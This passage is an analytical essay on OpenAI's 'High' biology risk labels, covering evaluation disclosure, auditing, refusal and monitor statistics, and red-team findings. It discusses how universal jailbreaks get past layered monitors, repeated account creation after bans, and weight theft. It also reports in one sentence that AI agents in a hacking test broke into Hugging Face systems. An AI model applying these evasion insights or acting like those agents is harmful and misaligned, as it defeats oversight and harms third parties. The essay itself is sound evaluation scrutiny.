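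They also found that OpenAI's choice of method affected what readers could learn in one case. In the o3 card, o3 and the older o1 tied at 59% on SecureBio's virology questions, which OpenAI had given in an easier format with a single correct answer to pick. When SecureBio required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI used the easier format again for ChatGPT agent, which may be one reason the agent seemed no better at virology than earlier models, although it also showed no improvement on a few virology questions that SecureBio picked by hand. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to the harder format on SecureBio's recommendation.

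### The "Pro" models

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its models, which spend much more computation on each question. In March 2026, it released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card, though it published one for the standard GPT-5.4 Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that OpenAI had released probably the world's best system for biological research without publishing any safety tests of it. They had noticed the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard model and getting a surprisingly good score.

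Readers pointed out that a Pro version is probably the same model, run several times on each question with the best answer selected. OpenAI had skipped separate cards for Pro versions since o3-pro, on the grounds that the standard model's results covered both. Mahajan and his co-author accepted this and corrected their post, but part of their complaint stands. In August 2025, OpenAI had run its biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version too, because the extra computation can raise scores and the model was near the High threshold, and that reasoning applies to later models. SecureBio has since reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63% on World-Class Biology and the standard GPT-5.2 scored 56%, excluding questions they refused. The Pro figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Mahajan and his co-author thought a catastrophe was highly unlikely,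 largely because OpenAI's filters for weapons-related content still applied. Their main objection was that researchers no longer knew what the strongest available system could do.

### Secrecy as a defense

AI companies often reply that publishing more would help attackers. Anthropic made this argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), adding that some safety information is commercially sensitive. The argument is plainly correct for some material, such as a model answer to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous.

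The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to keep a threshold secret. Learning that OpenAI would worry about a score above 50% teaches an attacker nothing about growing a virus. Publishing the threshold would also probably attract few attackers beyond those already drawn by OpenAI's announcement of the High label. Ho and Berg doubted that the need for secrecy fully explained what companies left out, since they also omitted harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, recommends in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that developers publish an example question from each benchmark with the hazardous parts removed. When material must stay private, McCaslin and colleagues would give the developer full credit if an independent body had seen it and vouched for it in the report.

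SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, and its report is a good example of how much a tester can safely publish. SecureBio gave the model's scores, the dates and settings of the tests, and how often the model refused. It also disclosed that it had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model. SecureBio thought the model's refusals probably made it less helpful to novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan. Under SecureBio's rules, developers can have confidential business information removed from its reports, but not unfavorable results.

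Barak and Gu rightly reply that precaution is meant for cases where proof is missing, but most of these critics were asking for OpenAI's reasons, which a company can give even when it is uncertain. Readers still don't know what would lead OpenAI to drop the High label or withhold it from the next model.

### An auditor who can see the evidence

If some of the evidence has to stay secret, an independent auditor could inspect it and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see internal documents, interview staff and choose their own criteria instead of using only the company's. It describes four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. The next level relies less on what the company tells the auditor. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious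 deception by the company, but the authors think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

An auditor could settle several questions about OpenAI's biology labels, including whether OpenAI fixed its indicative scores before it ran the tests, whether o3 passed any of them, and whether members of the Safety Advisory Group disagreed. But OpenAI itself doesn't know how much a model with a high test score helps a novice in a real laboratory, so an auditor could not settle that.

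The auditor would also have to be independent of a company that may be paying for the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accountants in the United States. Some co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could gain work from the proposal, but these rules would also restrict their employers.

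Companies began trying something similar in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave a team from METR access much like an employee's and said that METR would publish its findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access in September. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that OpenAI had chosen credible partners but had not kept the promise.

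By early December, the head of research at Apollo, one of the pilot's four partners, had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). SecureBio is not one of the partners, so the pilot may do little to help outsiders check a biology label.

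Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, described doubts about both the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for assessing them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* For biology, the state of the science is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of independence, since an honest auditor without a good test may only be able to report that nobody knows whether a model is High. Such a report would still have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 without the High label.

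## Whether the safeguards were shown to be adequate

Even without knowing whether ChatGPT agent was really High, one can ask whether it would have been safe to release if it was. Until the summer of 2025, OpenAI had argued that its models were safe because they couldn't meaningfully help a novice. When it treated the agent as High, it stopped relying on that argument and instead relied on refusals, monitors, account bans and the security of the model's weights. Critics could reasonably expect evidence that these safeguards worked.

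### What OpenAI would have to show

For the agent, OpenAI published a summary of an internal report rather than a full safety case, and left out details that might help an attacker. OpenAI claimed that with the safeguards in place, users could not cause severe harm by the routes it had mapped. It also claimed that if dangerous help did get through, it would notice and respond before the harm was severe, and that extra security made it less likely that someone would steal a version of the model that never refuses.

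To support those claims, OpenAI would need good grounds for its estimate of how much help an attacker needs, because a defense that stops someone who needs fifty answers may fail against someone who needs two. It would need to know how often a determined user gets dangerous answers, and whether it can ban that user before they have learned enough. It would also have to say which thieves its security can keep out, and set a more definite standard for tolerable failure than its policy's "sufficiently minimize".

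OpenAI's reasoning was more modest than the word "cannot" suggests, since it conceded that somebody might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts, and it expected to hear about publicly known ones, partly through the rewards it pays for reports, and fix them. If an attacker kept a jailbreak secret, OpenAI would have to catch that person from their conversations.

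### What the percentages measure

OpenAI published success rates of 88% and 97% for the model's own safety training and 84% for the monitor. All three come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made hard, so they don't measure the share of dangerous requests stopped in ordinary use.

The agent responded safely to 88% of prompts written by experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who were trying to get information that OpenAI had trained the model to withhold. It responded safely to 97% of prompts that resembled real traffic and that OpenAI had filtered until they were mostly about weapons or dual-use biology. These are not quite refusal rates, because OpenAI also counted a response as safe if it answered a dual-use question in terms too general to act on. OpenAI's earlier model o4-mini, which it had not treated as High, responded safely to 78% of the red-teamers' prompts and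 about 90% of those resembling real traffic.

The monitor caught 84% of the dangerous examples in a set that biologists had labeled by hand. Some examples were borderline, and others were jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the figure probably understates how well the monitor detects plainly dangerous text. But it may overstate how well the monitor detects new attacks, since OpenAI had presumably improved the monitor with those earlier failures in mind.

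The monitor also checks only what the fast topic filter passes to it. In a test on a realistic mix of conversations, that filter recognized 96% of biology content. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the monitor's, the two together would catch about 80% of dangerous answers in the hard test, compared with 84% for the monitor alone.

About a third of what the monitor flagged in the test was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that it would miss fewer dangerous answers, which is sensible when the monitor only blocks text but causes more trouble when flags lead to bans. Banning every user at the first flag would exclude many legitimate biologists, so a company has to wait for more evidence, which gives an attacker more tries.

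OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model scored 92% on the red-teamers' prompts and 96% on the traffic-like ones, compared with 83% and 90% for o3. It reused the agent's monitor without retesting it. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer in many cases where older models would refuse, so the monitor may have had more borderline text to judge.

### Two layers and a persistent attacker

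The share of an attacker's requests that succeed depends heavily on whether the layers fail together. Suppose 12% of requests get past the model's training and the monitor misses 16% of dangerous answers. These are OpenAI's figures from different tests, so the result is only an illustration. If the monitor misses the same share of the answers that get past the model, 1.9% of requests succeed (12% × 16%). If both layers tend to fail on the same requests, the figure could be as high as 12%.

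Someone with a 1.9% chance of success per attempt has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.9808¹⁰⁰).

But the monitor would also block about ten dangerous answers in those 100 attempts, and each block would give OpenAI a reason to look at the account. If OpenAI bans the user at the first blocked answer, an attacker who needs one dangerous answer has a 16% chance of getting it before the ban. The chance is about 1 in 250 for an attacker who needs three, and about 1 in 90 million for one who needs ten.

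This defense is strong if attackers need a lot of help, and OpenAI and its advisers thought attackers would need weeks or months of it. It is much weaker against someone missing only a step or two. OpenAI's threat model included experts who want help making or modifying known pathogens, and these experts seem the most likely to need only a few answers.

An attacker's odds of getting all ten answers unflagged are also much better if the monitor's failures are correlated. A universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. Suppose that 16% of jailbreaks beat the monitor every time and the others never do. The monitor's average score would be the same as before, but about one in six attackers with a jailbreak would get all ten answers without being flagged. OpenAI was therefore right to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and an average success rate is weak evidence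 of whether it has stopped them.

Bans are also less useful if people can return. In the original example, an attacker who opened a new account after each ban would lose about 50 accounts on average before getting the ten answers they needed. That could be a serious obstacle or a minor one, depending on how well OpenAI recognizes returning users. OpenAI said it had measures against them but published no results. Stein-Perlman, who had complained about the missing thresholds for o3, didn't believe bans would work because he expected people to use several accounts. He thought the weakest assumption in OpenAI's case was that users couldn't persistently jailbreak the system.

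OpenAI tested its enforcement process once by running two days of red-teamers' conversations through it, and staff reviewed and banned every red-teamer who had been active. That is encouraging, but red-teamers make many dangerous requests in a short time, and OpenAI did not report whether it would have noticed someone who asked a few careful questions a week. It also did not report how long the bans took.

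OpenAI also considered the risk that people could assemble something dangerous from answers that look harmless one at a time. It judged this risk to be low because of a test on people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology. They took one quiz about making a biological agent with the safeguarded ChatGPT agent available, and another with only search engines and similar resources. On one topic, people averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large benefit, and the results are good evidence against one, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit. Each quiz also lasted only an hour, so the study couldn't measure what a patient person could collect over many sessions.

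### What the red-teamers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to break ChatGPT agent's safeguards before launch. It began with o3 and an older set of protections, and over four rounds it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI had let the institute read the monitor's reasoning and the text of its content policy, advantages an ordinary attacker would lack.

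The seven attacks UK AISI found might be nearly all that existed or a small sample. OpenAI did not publish how many the institute found in each round. A falling count would suggest that few were left, while a steady count would suggest that there were many more. OpenAI also did not publish how many hours each attack took or whether a second team working separately had found the same ones. If two teams kept finding the same attacks, they had probably found most of them. When OpenAI released the agent, it still planned to send UK AISI the updated system for further tests.

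OpenAI's other testers had less success. Sixteen red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many cases it handled each way. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three weaknesses that let it get past some layers of protection but not all. It thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than the other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the protections relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure. If several defenses depend on one component, an attacker who defeats it may defeat them all, so multiplying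 their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the chance that they all fail.

The tests of GPT-5 are better evidence on whether the layers fail together. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biological fields to attack the model through its programming interface. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Only three produced specific, actionable information that OpenAI considered useful for a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, collected 277 good reports from 28,367 attempts and sorted them into six types. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each type. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out to be grading errors.

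These results are much better than 84%, and they suggest that the monitor usually catches jailbreaks that work on the model. But they are less conclusive than the figure of 58 out of 60 implies. If the monitor tends to catch or miss a whole type of jailbreak, OpenAI had only six separate observations, and a monitor that missed 39% of all types would still catch all six about one time in twenty. OpenAI also didn't say whether the contestants were trying to get past the monitor as well as the model.

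UK AISI, which knew how the monitor worked, found a jailbreak of GPT-5 that got past every layer. OpenAI wrote in its launch-day system card that this jailbreak was "being patched", and argued that anyone developing it would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. That is believable, since the system blocked Gray Swan's contestants once every four messages on average. But the argument doesn't cover someone who gets a finished jailbreak from a friend or a forum, because they wouldn't set off the flags that come from developing one on OpenAI's service.

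On this evidence, a casual novice would probably have got little dangerous help from either system, and even experts needed effort to get it. That is an achievement, but it is far from showing that users "cannot" cause severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on an internal report that may contain a stronger argument, but OpenAI did not publish it.

### How four companies compared

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman compared the safeguards of the four companies that had said their best models might have dangerous biological abilities. He worked from published documents and did no testing of his own. He described how well companies protect their model weights using a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. SL3 should stop criminal groups, and SL5 should stop the most capable states.

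| Company | Published case against misuse | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and decent evidence, the best of the four | Says it can stop organized criminals and corporate spies, but excludes many insiders |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan and decent evidence | Says it has sufficiently minimized the risk; he guessed slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Says SL2; he found this credible but too weak |
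| xAI | Mentions "filters" without explaining them | Says it can stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state; he found this very implausible |

He thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had shown their misuse safeguards to be fairly robust, but that neither had published a full and valid safety case. He was also unsure whether some companies kept their safeguards on all the time. OpenAI had addressed this point by saying that its monitors covered all of the agent's traffic.

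His ranking partly reflects how much each company disclosed. Google's safeguards may have been as good as OpenAI's, but its documents didn't give readers enough information to tell. He had more evidence about xAI, because its model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent even though the company reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests. He allowed that xAI might have intended its filters to be narrow, in which case they could still work on what they cover.

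### Stolen weights

Stein-Perlman was more worried about theft than about misuse through the companies' own services. A stolen model, like an openly downloadable one, runs without OpenAI's monitor or bans, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing. He thought SL3 was the right security level for the models of 2025 because even a criminal group with no interest in biology might steal a model for money or prestige and then publish it.

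Stein-Perlman could not tell whether OpenAI claimed to have met its own security standard for High models. OpenAI said that it had put the "associated safeguards" in place, which should include security under its framework, but it never said outright that it had met the standard. The agent's system card has one paragraph on security, which lists kinds of defenses and teams but doesn't name any attacker they could keep out. OpenAI used nearly the same paragraph for its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026. Stein-Perlman also thought the standard was so vague that an outsider could hardly prove OpenAI wrong if it did claim to meet it.

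Anthropic had been more specific, which gave Stein-Perlman more to criticize. Its security standard did not cover employees who have access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request it. He thought the exclusion probably applied to many people, and that it also weakened the protection against outsiders, since a hacker can often get in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic had added the exclusion just before the standard took effect for Claude Opus 4. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company couldn't have met the old version, though it may have had a better reason. The timing is still hard to excuse, because a security standard is written in advance to stop a company from adjusting it when a valuable model is ready.

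The danger from a stolen model depends on which models people can already download. Once open models are as good at biology as the stolen one, the theft adds little danger. Security is therefore most valuable while a model is ahead of every open model, as the leading companies' models were in the summer of 2025.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing check

OpenAI still treated its new models as High in biology in 2026, but it published much less about the safeguards for GPT-5.5. It wrote that persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but that the monitor caught the most important of these jailbreaks and the final system blocked every severe one that testers had found and verified. It did not report how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or what share of attempts succeeded. Blocking every known jailbreak is the least a company should do before launch, and it leaves the same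 uncertainty about unknown jailbreaks as patching the seven attacks did in 2025.

The sharpest public criticism of GPT-5.5's safeguards was about hacking. With only six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it provided had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final ones worked. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim wrote that the public was at the mercy of a company "grading its own homework". He accepted that the model might be perfectly safe, and that monitoring and bans gave some extra protection. But he objected that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI could have released it whatever the institute found.

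The biology safeguards block different content, so that jailbreak doesn't count against them. But Hashim's complaint about verification applies to biology at least as strongly. OpenAI's account of the biology tests named no outside body that had checked the final safeguards, and SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities that month, had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model. OpenAI also published nothing about UK AISI's biology attacks in 2025 that was as informative as the six-hour figure.

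### A weakness that SecureBio found in time

Outside testing worked better for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with the biology monitors switched off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tested them on tasks that involve getting around the checks DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. With the monitors off, the new model refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. In some of the other cases, it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. This reduces the immediate danger, but SecureBio thought the help could still transfer to harmful uses.

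SecureBio reported the weakness to OpenAI on 30 October, four days after getting access. On 6 November, SecureBio received updated versions, and the one without monitors now refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had blocked every request from the start, so an ordinary user would also have had to get past the monitors to benefit from the weakness.

The weakness in the model's own refusals was still worth fixing. SecureBio pointed out that someone might get past the monitors with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI may turn them off for vetted customers. In either case, the refusals are the main protection left. SecureBio found the problem only because OpenAI let it test one layer at a time. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a perfect score and missed that one of the two layers had almost stopped working on these tasks.

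A one-week repair is impressively fast, but the published result shows only that the updated model refuses the requests on this benchmark. Other requests may have been affected too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI disclosed changing which high-risk requests the new models refuse, after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. He was glad that the company had reported this plainly but described the problem as only partly mitigated.

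The episode also shows the risk of relying on old test results for new models. One early version in a model family that had refused all of these requests refused almost none of them, and OpenAI's 2025 figures could not have predicted that. Refusals can also change after a model is on sale. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so SecureBio now regularly repeats a test of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' responses hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That was probably an improvement, since the model should answer harmless prompts, but a system card written at launch could not have included it.

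## Whether the label cost OpenAI anything

OpenAI could have built effective safeguards while giving up very little. A suspicious reader might say the High label made the company look responsible, advertised how powerful its models were, and left it free to launch them anyway. Hardly any named critic made this accusation about ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 in particular. Mowshowitz mentioned the suspicion that Anthropic was trying to sell something, but only to argue that it didn't fit OpenAI. The accusation is still worth examining because OpenAI does benefit from seeming both powerful and careful.

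OpenAI's warnings got attention. When it announced in June 2025 that models rated High for biology were coming, Fortune (2025) reported that they could enable "individuals with no scientific background" to create dangerous agents. That goes further than OpenAI's definition, in which a novice has some relevant technical training, and it makes the models sound more impressive. However, the coverage is not evidence that OpenAI issued the warning for publicity.

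### When a precaution shows good faith

Economists call an act a costly signal when it reveals something about whoever does it, because a different sort of person would find it too expensive. Suppose a label brings a company a benefit *B*, mostly in reputation, at a cost *C*. A company that cares about preventing attacks gets a further benefit, *V*, from making one less likely. The caring company will apply the label if *B + V* is greater than *C*, while a company that cares only about itself will do so only if *B* alone is greater than *C*. The label tells the two apart only when

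*B < C < B + V*

If the label's benefit to a company's reputation outweighs its drawbacks, sincere and insincere companies will both apply it, and outsiders will learn nothing about their motives. Suppose a reader gives a company a 50% chance of being sincere and assumes that every sincere company would apply the label. Seeing the label should raise that estimate to only 56% if 80% of insincere companies would also apply it, but to 91% if 10% would.

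People who defend the label as an inexpensive precaution can't also cite it as proof that OpenAI sacrifices profit for safety, though an inexpensive safeguard can still protect people.

OpenAI could have claimed the label for o3 in April 2025, and xAI could have claimed it that summer for Grok 4, which had very high virology scores, but neither company did. This counts against the strongest version of the charge, that the label was free publicity. Either the label had some drawbacks, or the companies valued the publicity less than a cynic would suppose.

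### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI did not say how much the biology safeguards it introduced in 2025 cost. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the most concrete figure, reporting over 700,000 hours of computing, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $1.4 million. The figure is not specific to biology, and it leaves out staff, outside testers and the monitors that check live conversations. The full cost was probably several times larger, but still modest for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

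OpenAI had less new work to do for later labels. It built its monitor for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and reused it for GPT-5 three weeks later. For GPT-5.4, in March 2026, it again applied the biology safeguards it had described for GPT-5. The ChatGPT agent label is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to spend money than most later ones.

Running costs may have risen, because OpenAI extended the label to models that far more people use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes the first of its fast "Instant" models to count as High in biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update that August gave free users a new default model, and OpenAI treated both models it introduced that day as High. Checking everyday conversations on a free service is a larger job than checking an agent for paying subscribers.

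### The cost to biologists

Refusals are a different kind of drawback because they affect scientists first. OpenAI had tried to reduce the problem by training GPT-5 to give safe partial answers, and it reported that this made the reasoning model both safer and substantially more helpful than o3. But that result covers requests of all kinds, and biologists who need an exact procedure may get little from a general explanation.

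OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much the safeguards can interfere with the model's answers. For each test, it reports the model's ordinary score and a second score that counts refusals as correct. The difference is roughly the share of questions the model refused to answer.

| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Ordinary score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
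|---|---|---|---|
| Virology lab problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in scientists' own protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The gap is 15 percentage points on the scientists' own protocols, or about 23 of the 156 questions. These come from real lab work, so at least some of the refusals would probably have hindered ordinary research. The gap is proportionally larger on the tacit-knowledge test, at 16 of 60 questions, but those questions follow the stages of making a biological weapon, and OpenAI presumably wants the model to refuse many of them.

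OpenAI acknowledged that Astra refused notably more often than its earlier models on some of these tests. It also reported that, across all subjects combined, Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests. Both can be true because very few people ask a chatbot for help with virus cultures, so a model can become more frustrating for virologists even as it becomes easier for almost everyone else to use.

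These results don't show how often working biologists are refused, or whether they then rephrase the question, ask a colleague or give up. OpenAI could at least roughly count the legitimate researchers whose questions its monitors block, and publishing that count would help show how much the safeguards slow research. A refusal costs OpenAI money only if the scientist cancels a subscription or moves to a competitor. Moving may not help much, because Anthropic has similar safeguards. If customers have no better option, their frustration is weak evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice.

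### What OpenAI gained

Vetted access is partly a burden on OpenAI, which has to check who the scientists are and how well they protect their accounts. It has also become a way for OpenAI to offer specialized products. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with good security. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still lists trust-based access among the safeguards for the next version.

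The program has brought OpenAI useful partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, which works to speed up vaccines against epidemics. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US government and allied teams, and it pays for some of the developers' access. The work may do a great deal of good, but it also gives OpenAI standing with governments and scientists, and the same announcement cited the company's High designation of ChatGPT agent as part of its safety record.

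OpenAI gave up little control by applying the label. It made both 2025 designations itself and announced each on the model's launch day, and praise such as Teran's followed within days. The US government later put more pressure on OpenAI's release schedule than the biology label had. In June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of partners. It released the model more widely in July.

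The 2025 labels cost OpenAI some money and made its products somewhat less convenient to use, but there is no sign that either label delayed a launch. A company that cared only about its reputation could easily have made the same choice, so the labels are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. They do show that it was willing to spend money on more than an announcement.

### gpt-oss and the price of labeling o3

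A High label would have been a much bigger obstacle to releasing an open-weight model, because monitors and account bans cannot protect a model that anyone can download. OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, the same week as GPT-5.

To estimate the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Their paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training it, with web access, on tasks related to creating biological threats. The maliciously tuned version did worse than o3, which OpenAI judged to be below High. It might have made open models marginally more capable in biology, but not substantially so. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

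This is a much tougher test than measuring a model as its developer ships it. But the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if one accepts OpenAI's disputed judgment that o3 was not High. If o3 was High, a model that scored somewhat lower could have been High too.

The thresholds OpenAI published in 2026 make its judgment about o3 look less sound. OpenAI set 31% as the indicative threshold for the virology questions, and o3 had scored 42% when SecureBio tested it in the same format. But o3 had scored well below the 54% threshold on published protocols, and OpenAI does not specify how many tests a model must pass to count as High. The later thresholds therefore show that o3 would have passed at least one of the four tests, but not that it was High.

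gpt-oss is the best answer to the claim that the label is always cheap. If OpenAI had labeled o3 High in April, it could not have defended gpt-oss in August by pointing out that the model was weaker than o3. It would have needed a different argument, or safeguards that survive on a stranger's computer. The label could have cost OpenAI a launch.

That also gave OpenAI a reason to avoid applying the label to o3. No public evidence suggests that this influenced its decision, and its other argument, that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, doesn't depend on o3. A weakness of that argument is that every developer can truthfully say its model is only slightly more capable than the last one released, and after ten such releases the total change may be large.

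### What High came to mean

OpenAI kept treating its leading models as High, but its descriptions of the evidence varied. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence and wrote that the GPT-5.2 models "remain on the cusp" of the threshold. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped both statements from the biology section for GPT-5.4 and wrote only that it was treating the model as High.

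In July, OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.6 models should be "precautionarily" treated as High, and that studies of how much models help people in real laboratories might change this conclusion. The August update left out the word, but OpenAI used it again in September for GPT-6 Astra, with the same caveat about laboratory studies. So the label was still a precaution 14 months after ChatGPT agent, and the changes in wording in between probably reflect how OpenAI drafts its documents more than anything about the models. OpenAI applied the High label again in November, to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

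By July 2026, OpenAI had partly answered the complaint that readers could not connect its test scores to the label. It was publishing an indicative threshold for each of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and it based GPT-5.6's label on the model exceeding three of them. GPT-6 Astra also exceeded three. But OpenAI thought that two of those three tests might be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between strong models, and it was considering retiring them. Without them, Astra exceeds the threshold on only one of the two remaining tests.

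The label has also become less informative. When OpenAI first used it, it showed that the company considered ChatGPT agent more worrying than o3. By the summer of 2026, both the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna had it, so it no longer distinguished between them. Nor did it reflect how much the models had improved. GPT-5 had averaged about 48% on SecureBio's World-Class Biology benchmark, while the best configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68%. That is a large gap between two models with the same label, although the test settings may have differed.

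The label could become informative again if OpenAI removed it from a model, or if a model reached Critical in biology. Neither looked close in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed none of OpenAI's four tests for Critical, although OpenAI said it was difficult to set thresholds for most of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

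### The Critical label for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has applied a more burdensome label in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced that its tests of Astra could not rule out Critical capability, the level above High. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did reach that level. In one test, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws. In another, it built a working attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer.

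OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* pointed out that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also added a system that monitors the model for unauthorized actions, at what it called "significant compute cost".

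OpenAI had reasons other than the label for some of what it gave up that summer. It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its hacking tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would probably have wanted tighter security after that however it had classified Astra.

OpenAI's hacking label was Critical and its biology label was High, so the contrast does not necessarily mean that it takes hacking more seriously than biology. Its policy requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, so that label ought to be a greater burden. OpenAI's earlier reasoning about High cybersecurity was much closer to its reasoning about biology. In March 2026, it treated GPT-5.4 as High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model had the relevant abilities, though it was not certain.

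Evidence is also easier to get in cybersecurity. Testers can run an attack and see within hours whether it works, which helps explain how OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in weeks. OpenAI would need to watch novices attempt months of laboratory work to reach a similar finding about biology.

Even under the Critical label, OpenAI made the final decision. It judged the new safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had reached the highest risk level in its policy.

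## Reasons to doubt that the models bring a biological attack closer

Most critics of OpenAI's tests and safeguards took the danger seriously and wanted more protection. Other people doubt that models like ChatGPT agent brought an attack any closer. Some say anyone could already find the information. Others say laboratory skill and materials are the real barrier, or that few of the people who could make a biological weapon want to. These arguments are independent, and the last doesn't affect whether a model qualifies as High.

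### A review of the evidence up to mid-2025

Peppin and colleagues made the fullest academic case for doubt in a literature review, which they posted in December 2024. They presented the final version at a conference in June 2025, a few weeks before ChatGPT agent came out.

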